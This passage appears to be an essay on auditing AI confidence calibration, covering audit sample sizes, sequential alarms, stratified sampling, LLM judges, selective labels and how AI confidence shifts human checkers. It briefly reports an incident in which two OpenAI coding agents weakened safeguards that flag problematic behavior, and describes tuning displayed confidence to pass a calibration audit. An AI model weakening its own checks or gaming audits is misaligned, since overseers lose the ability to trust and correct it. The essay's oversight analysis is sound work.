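OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. A checker who pooled equal numbers of outcomes from both months would get a success rate of about 35%, which doesn't match the rate in either month.

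OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents' abilities may not have doubled. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that reported 50% confidence on every task and did equal numbers of both types would succeed 52% of the time and look well calibrated overall, but it would be underconfident by 29 points on monitoring and overconfident by 25 on coding. If coding then grew to 80% of its work, its success rate would fall to 36% even though the agent had not changed.

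Once someone separates the tasks, about four checked tasks would be enough to tell a success rate of 79% from one of 25%, according to the sample-size formula. But in experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues, people separated tasks only partly. Failing to separate them fully would be more harmful with OpenAI's agents, because their success on one task is weak evidence of their success on the other.

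Benchmark results have the same limit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index.

Even known changes to a system make its calibration harder to check. Epoch published results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and for their successors in November. A company that can check 40 outputs a month and starts a new record with each version may never collect 150 outcomes for any version. Keeping the old outcomes makes the sample larger, but adds data from a system the company no longer uses. A compromise is to count the old outcomes as a smaller number of new ones. The right number depends on how much the versions differ, which the company doesn't know at first.

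Massey and Wu's finding that people misjudge changes probably carries over to people who supervise AI outputs. Gallistel and colleagues found that people follow a changing rate well, but this is less likely to carry over because their participants saw every outcome.

### What an audit of 40 answers can show

Suppose an AI gives many answers with 95% confidence, and a supervisor wants to know whether it is right 95% of the time or only 90%. By the formula used earlier, the supervisor would need to check about 150 answers, or 170 with NIST's correction.

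If the supervisor checks only 40 answers, an alarm at five errors keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5% but detects the 90% predictor only 37% of the time. On average, a calibrated AI would make two errors and the overconfident one four, a difference too small to detect reliably. Finding exactly two errors would favor 95% accuracy over 90% by only about 2 to 1, and a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would run from 83% to 99%. Although the AI would have been 95% accurate on the 40 checked answers, its accuracy on the rest would remain very uncertain.

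Forty answers are enough to find larger faults. An AI that was right only 75% of the time would set off the same alarm 98% of the time. Large faults do occur. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on difficult questions with images and found all of them overconfident on average, by about 10 to 60 points.

Supervisors often check results as they arrive and stop when the record looks bad. With a fixed threshold, this produces extra false alarms, because each check is another chance for a calibrated AI to cross the threshold by bad luck. One safer rule, for an AI that claims 95% confidence, tracks the odds that it is right 90% of the time rather than 95%. The odds start at 1, double after each error and are multiplied by 18/19 after each right answer. The supervisor raises the alarm when the odds reach 20 to 1. If the AI is calibrated,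 the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the supervisor watches. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the alarm comes after an average of 145 to 180 answers.

Two recent methods give the same kind of protection to people who want an estimate rather than an alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), software decides at random whether to send each case to a person as it arrives, and people can stop checking as soon as the estimate is precise enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to choose which records in a fixed dataset to verify next, based on predictions of where the labels need correcting. In its experiments, the method typically needed substantially fewer checks than others with the same guarantee.

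### Using the AI's confidence to choose the sample

An audit can make use of stated confidence without trusting it. Choi and colleagues sort the outputs into groups by confidence and check a random sample from each. If group $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of all outputs and a share $\hat\theta_j$ of its sample is right, the estimate of overall accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j.$$

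The confidence figures only determine which group an answer belongs to, so miscalibration does not bias the estimate. If the groups differ in accuracy, sorting the answers into them also makes the estimate more precise.

How the checks are divided among groups of answers matters more. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it answered 80.5% correctly. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.5 points when larger groups received proportionally more checks and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helped slightly with proportional checks but made the estimate much worse with equal numbers. Equal numbers did poorly because most answers fell into a few groups.

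A proportional sample is suitable for estimating overall accuracy. However, checking whether predictions made with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time still requires about 150 checks at that level, and a proportional sample may not include that many.

Having a second AI check the answers seems cheaper, but people must first measure how often it makes mistakes. If it accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, and accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the true accuracy is

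$$\theta=\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is correct about 86% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. But by Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring the judge's error rates well enough takes over twice as many human checks as auditing the model directly. The judge's weakness is that it accepts half of the wrong answers, and its overall accuracy is still high because most of the model's answers are right.

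In their tests, using a model as a judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Even this comparison favors the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test them on. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution.

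### Outcomes that depend on people's decisions

Many organizations learn the outcomes only of the outputs that people acted on, which biases even a long record. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 900 are right. Users act on 95% of the right answers and on half of the wrong ones, because some of the wrong ones look odd to them. The organization then learns the outcomes of 905 answers, of which 855, or about 94%, are right, so the AI appears well calibrated even though only 90% of all its answers were right.

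| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers users acted on | 855 | 50 | 94.5% |
| Answers users rejected | 45 | 50 | 47.4% |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

The AI looks almost perfectly calibrated in the record of answers that users acted on. This record correctly measures how often the organization's accepted answers are right, but much of that accuracy comes from the users' caution. If the organization later removed the users to save money, its error rate would rise from 5.5% to 10%. Someone who checked only the rejected answers would make the opposite mistake and conclude that 95% confidence meant the AI was right less than half the time.

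More outcomes of the same kind do not help. Without information about the 95 rejected answers, the number of right answers could be anything from 855 to 950, so the true accuracy could still be the stated 95%. Checking a random 30 of the rejected answers would help a lot. If 14 were right, the weighted estimate would be 90%. Random selection would also offset the tendency, seen in Sah and colleagues' second study, to check confident advisers less often.

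Sometimes nobody can check the rejected cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem in bail decisions, where courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a trial or commit another crime. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels.

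*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining a model only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete outcomes would support. In its example, every case that the deployed model accepts belongs to one type and succeeds, so further outcomes would all be successes and would contain no information about the other type.

In medicine, treatment decisions can also hide outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is known, and experts' opinions of what would have happened for patients whose treatment decisions left the outcome unknown. Using these opinions is better than leaving such patients out, but it is a weaker test than using actual outcomes,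 because the model and the experts may make the same mistakes.

### How an AI changes the checker's own confidence

A checker who never sees outcomes can still compare an AI's answers and confidence with their own. This works only if the checker's judgments are independent of the AI's, and two experiments suggest that people's confidence is less independent than their answers.

In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants were right about 64% of the time throughout. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and part of the shift remained when they worked alone again.

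This change made most people's calibration worse, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident during the second stage but still less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and moves from 74% to 77% confidence gets closer to the AI's confidence but becomes more overconfident. People's confidence was weakly related to their accuracy at the start, but this relationship was no longer detectable afterwards.

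Participants always gave their own answer to a question before they saw the AI's answer to it, but their confidence still shifted because they had seen the AI's confidence on earlier questions. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made every decision while they watched. Immediate feedback weakened the shift, and with feedback, people's first and last stages did not differ significantly. A supervisor who mostly watches and rarely learns outcomes would therefore be among the most exposed to this shift.

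Every group in that experiment worked with the AI, so practice alone could explain some of the change. The white-blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* is stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned 300 novices to one of three displays of the same classifier. The novices estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 images, they learned the true answer after each judgment. For the next 100, they saw the AI's prediction but not the true answer, and in the final test they saw neither.

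One group saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its 94% accuracy, which were mostly below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The calibration term of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who had seen the cautious display and hardly changed in the other two groups. Users' calibration therefore improved most with the cautious display, even though the classifier's own calibration term was worse with that display (0.036) than with the adjusted one (0.005).

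The researchers described people's errors with a line in log odds like the one in Li and Steyvers' learning model. If a person's stated probability is $x$, the actual chance that the cell is a blast is given by

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{blast})=\beta+\alpha\,\text{logit}(x).$$

Calibrated people have $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, and an $\alpha$ below 1 means that their probabilities are too extreme. In the group with the cautious display, the average $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 before people saw the AI to 0.55 afterwards. With these values, cells that people called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 68% of the time for the earlier judgments and about 77% for the later ones.

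They had learned to be less certain in general but showed no sign of having learned which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The results of both experiments make sense because a confident AI raises overconfident people's confidence further above their accuracy, even when the AI's confidence matches its own accuracy. A cautious AI brings their confidence closer to their accuracy.

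After long use, then, a checker's feeling that the AI is too sure is a weak test. The checker's own answers may still be a useful second opinion if they come before the AI's, since seeing the AI's answers first can change them too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose treatments less accurately when they saw inaccurate AI predictions than when they worked alone. Hiding these predictions raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, only a partial recovery, and clinicians without experience of AI made more false negatives.

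### Confidence adjusted to pass the check

In the laboratory, researchers fixed the AI's confidence in advance, whereas developers of real systems can change it once they know how people will check it. This is often an improvement, since a checker would want a known bias subtracted. But it can also make a good calibration record less informative.

Suppose an AI gives 95% confidence to 100 hard answers, of which 90 are right. Its developer could lower the confidence of these answers to 90%, or could instead lower the confidence of 100 easy answers, all of them right, from 100% to 95%. In the second case, 190 of the 200 answers given 95% confidence would be right, so the AI would pass a calibration audit at that level while still being overconfident about the hard answers. Checking discrimination as well would reveal the change, because the AI would now give these easy and hard answers the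 same confidence. Auditors can also group answers by difficulty and keep their test cases away from the people who adjust the system.

Developers may also adjust the displayed confidence to help users. The white-blood-cell paper suggests that cautious displays might help people learn, but notes earlier evidence that more extreme displays can help them make better decisions. It argues that developers should keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any change to it. An auditor would need to record both the calibrated probability and the displayed one. Otherwise, a display designed for teaching would look like a fault in the AI, or an overconfident display would pass the audit because the underlying probability was calibrated.

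An AI agent may also be able to tamper with the check itself. According to an October 2026 OpenAI incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The incident is a reason to keep audit records where the audited system cannot alter them, though it did not concern confidence.

### Personal impressions and statistical audits

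Most of the weaknesses found in the laboratory affect how people collect and weigh evidence, and an audit can do both for them. Random selection prevents people from checking only the answers they doubt or remember. A written count gives early and late errors equal weight and includes the right answers that nobody noticed. The result does not depend on how trustworthy the AI sounds or how often it agrees with the checker. Audits are most useful for finding small faults in good systems, where the evidence builds up too slowly for people to notice.

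Random audits are much less useful for catching rare, dangerous errors. If one output in a thousand contains such an error, a random audit of 150 outputs will include one only 14% of the time. A user who knows the subject may notice the error first, and may also notice kinds of failure that the audit's designers never thought of. The user's suspicion is a good reason to start an audit, but the audit should use new cases, because the ones that caused the suspicion will make the AI look worse than it is.

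Auditors must also decide what counts as correct, and the stated confidence has to refer to the same thing they count. In Epoch's October tests, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet by an employer's standard every task would have needed revision or rejection. An agent that was 65% confident in its work could look calibrated to an auditor who counted requirements and very overconfident to one who counted finished tasks.

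Mistakes by the auditor also matter. An auditor who catches every error but wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty will report about 90% accuracy for an AI that is right 95% of the time. These mistakes alone would produce a five-point gap, as large as the one the audit was meant to detect, and checking more answers would not remove it.

Putting all cases in one group can hide large errors in opposite directions, as in the example based on OpenAI's tasks, but using more groups requires more checks and raises the risk of false alarms. At 150 checks per group, ten groups need about 1,500. If an auditor tests 20 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. It is therefore best to choose the groups beforehand, according to where an error would change what people do, and to confirm any surprising result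 with new cases.

Someone must also decide when the system has changed enough to need a new record. New instructions, new tools or a different mix of tasks can matter as much as a new model version. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks after each change would help to separate changes in the AI from changes in its work. Overseers would still need to sample current work, because the fixed tasks gradually become less typical of what people ask the system to do.
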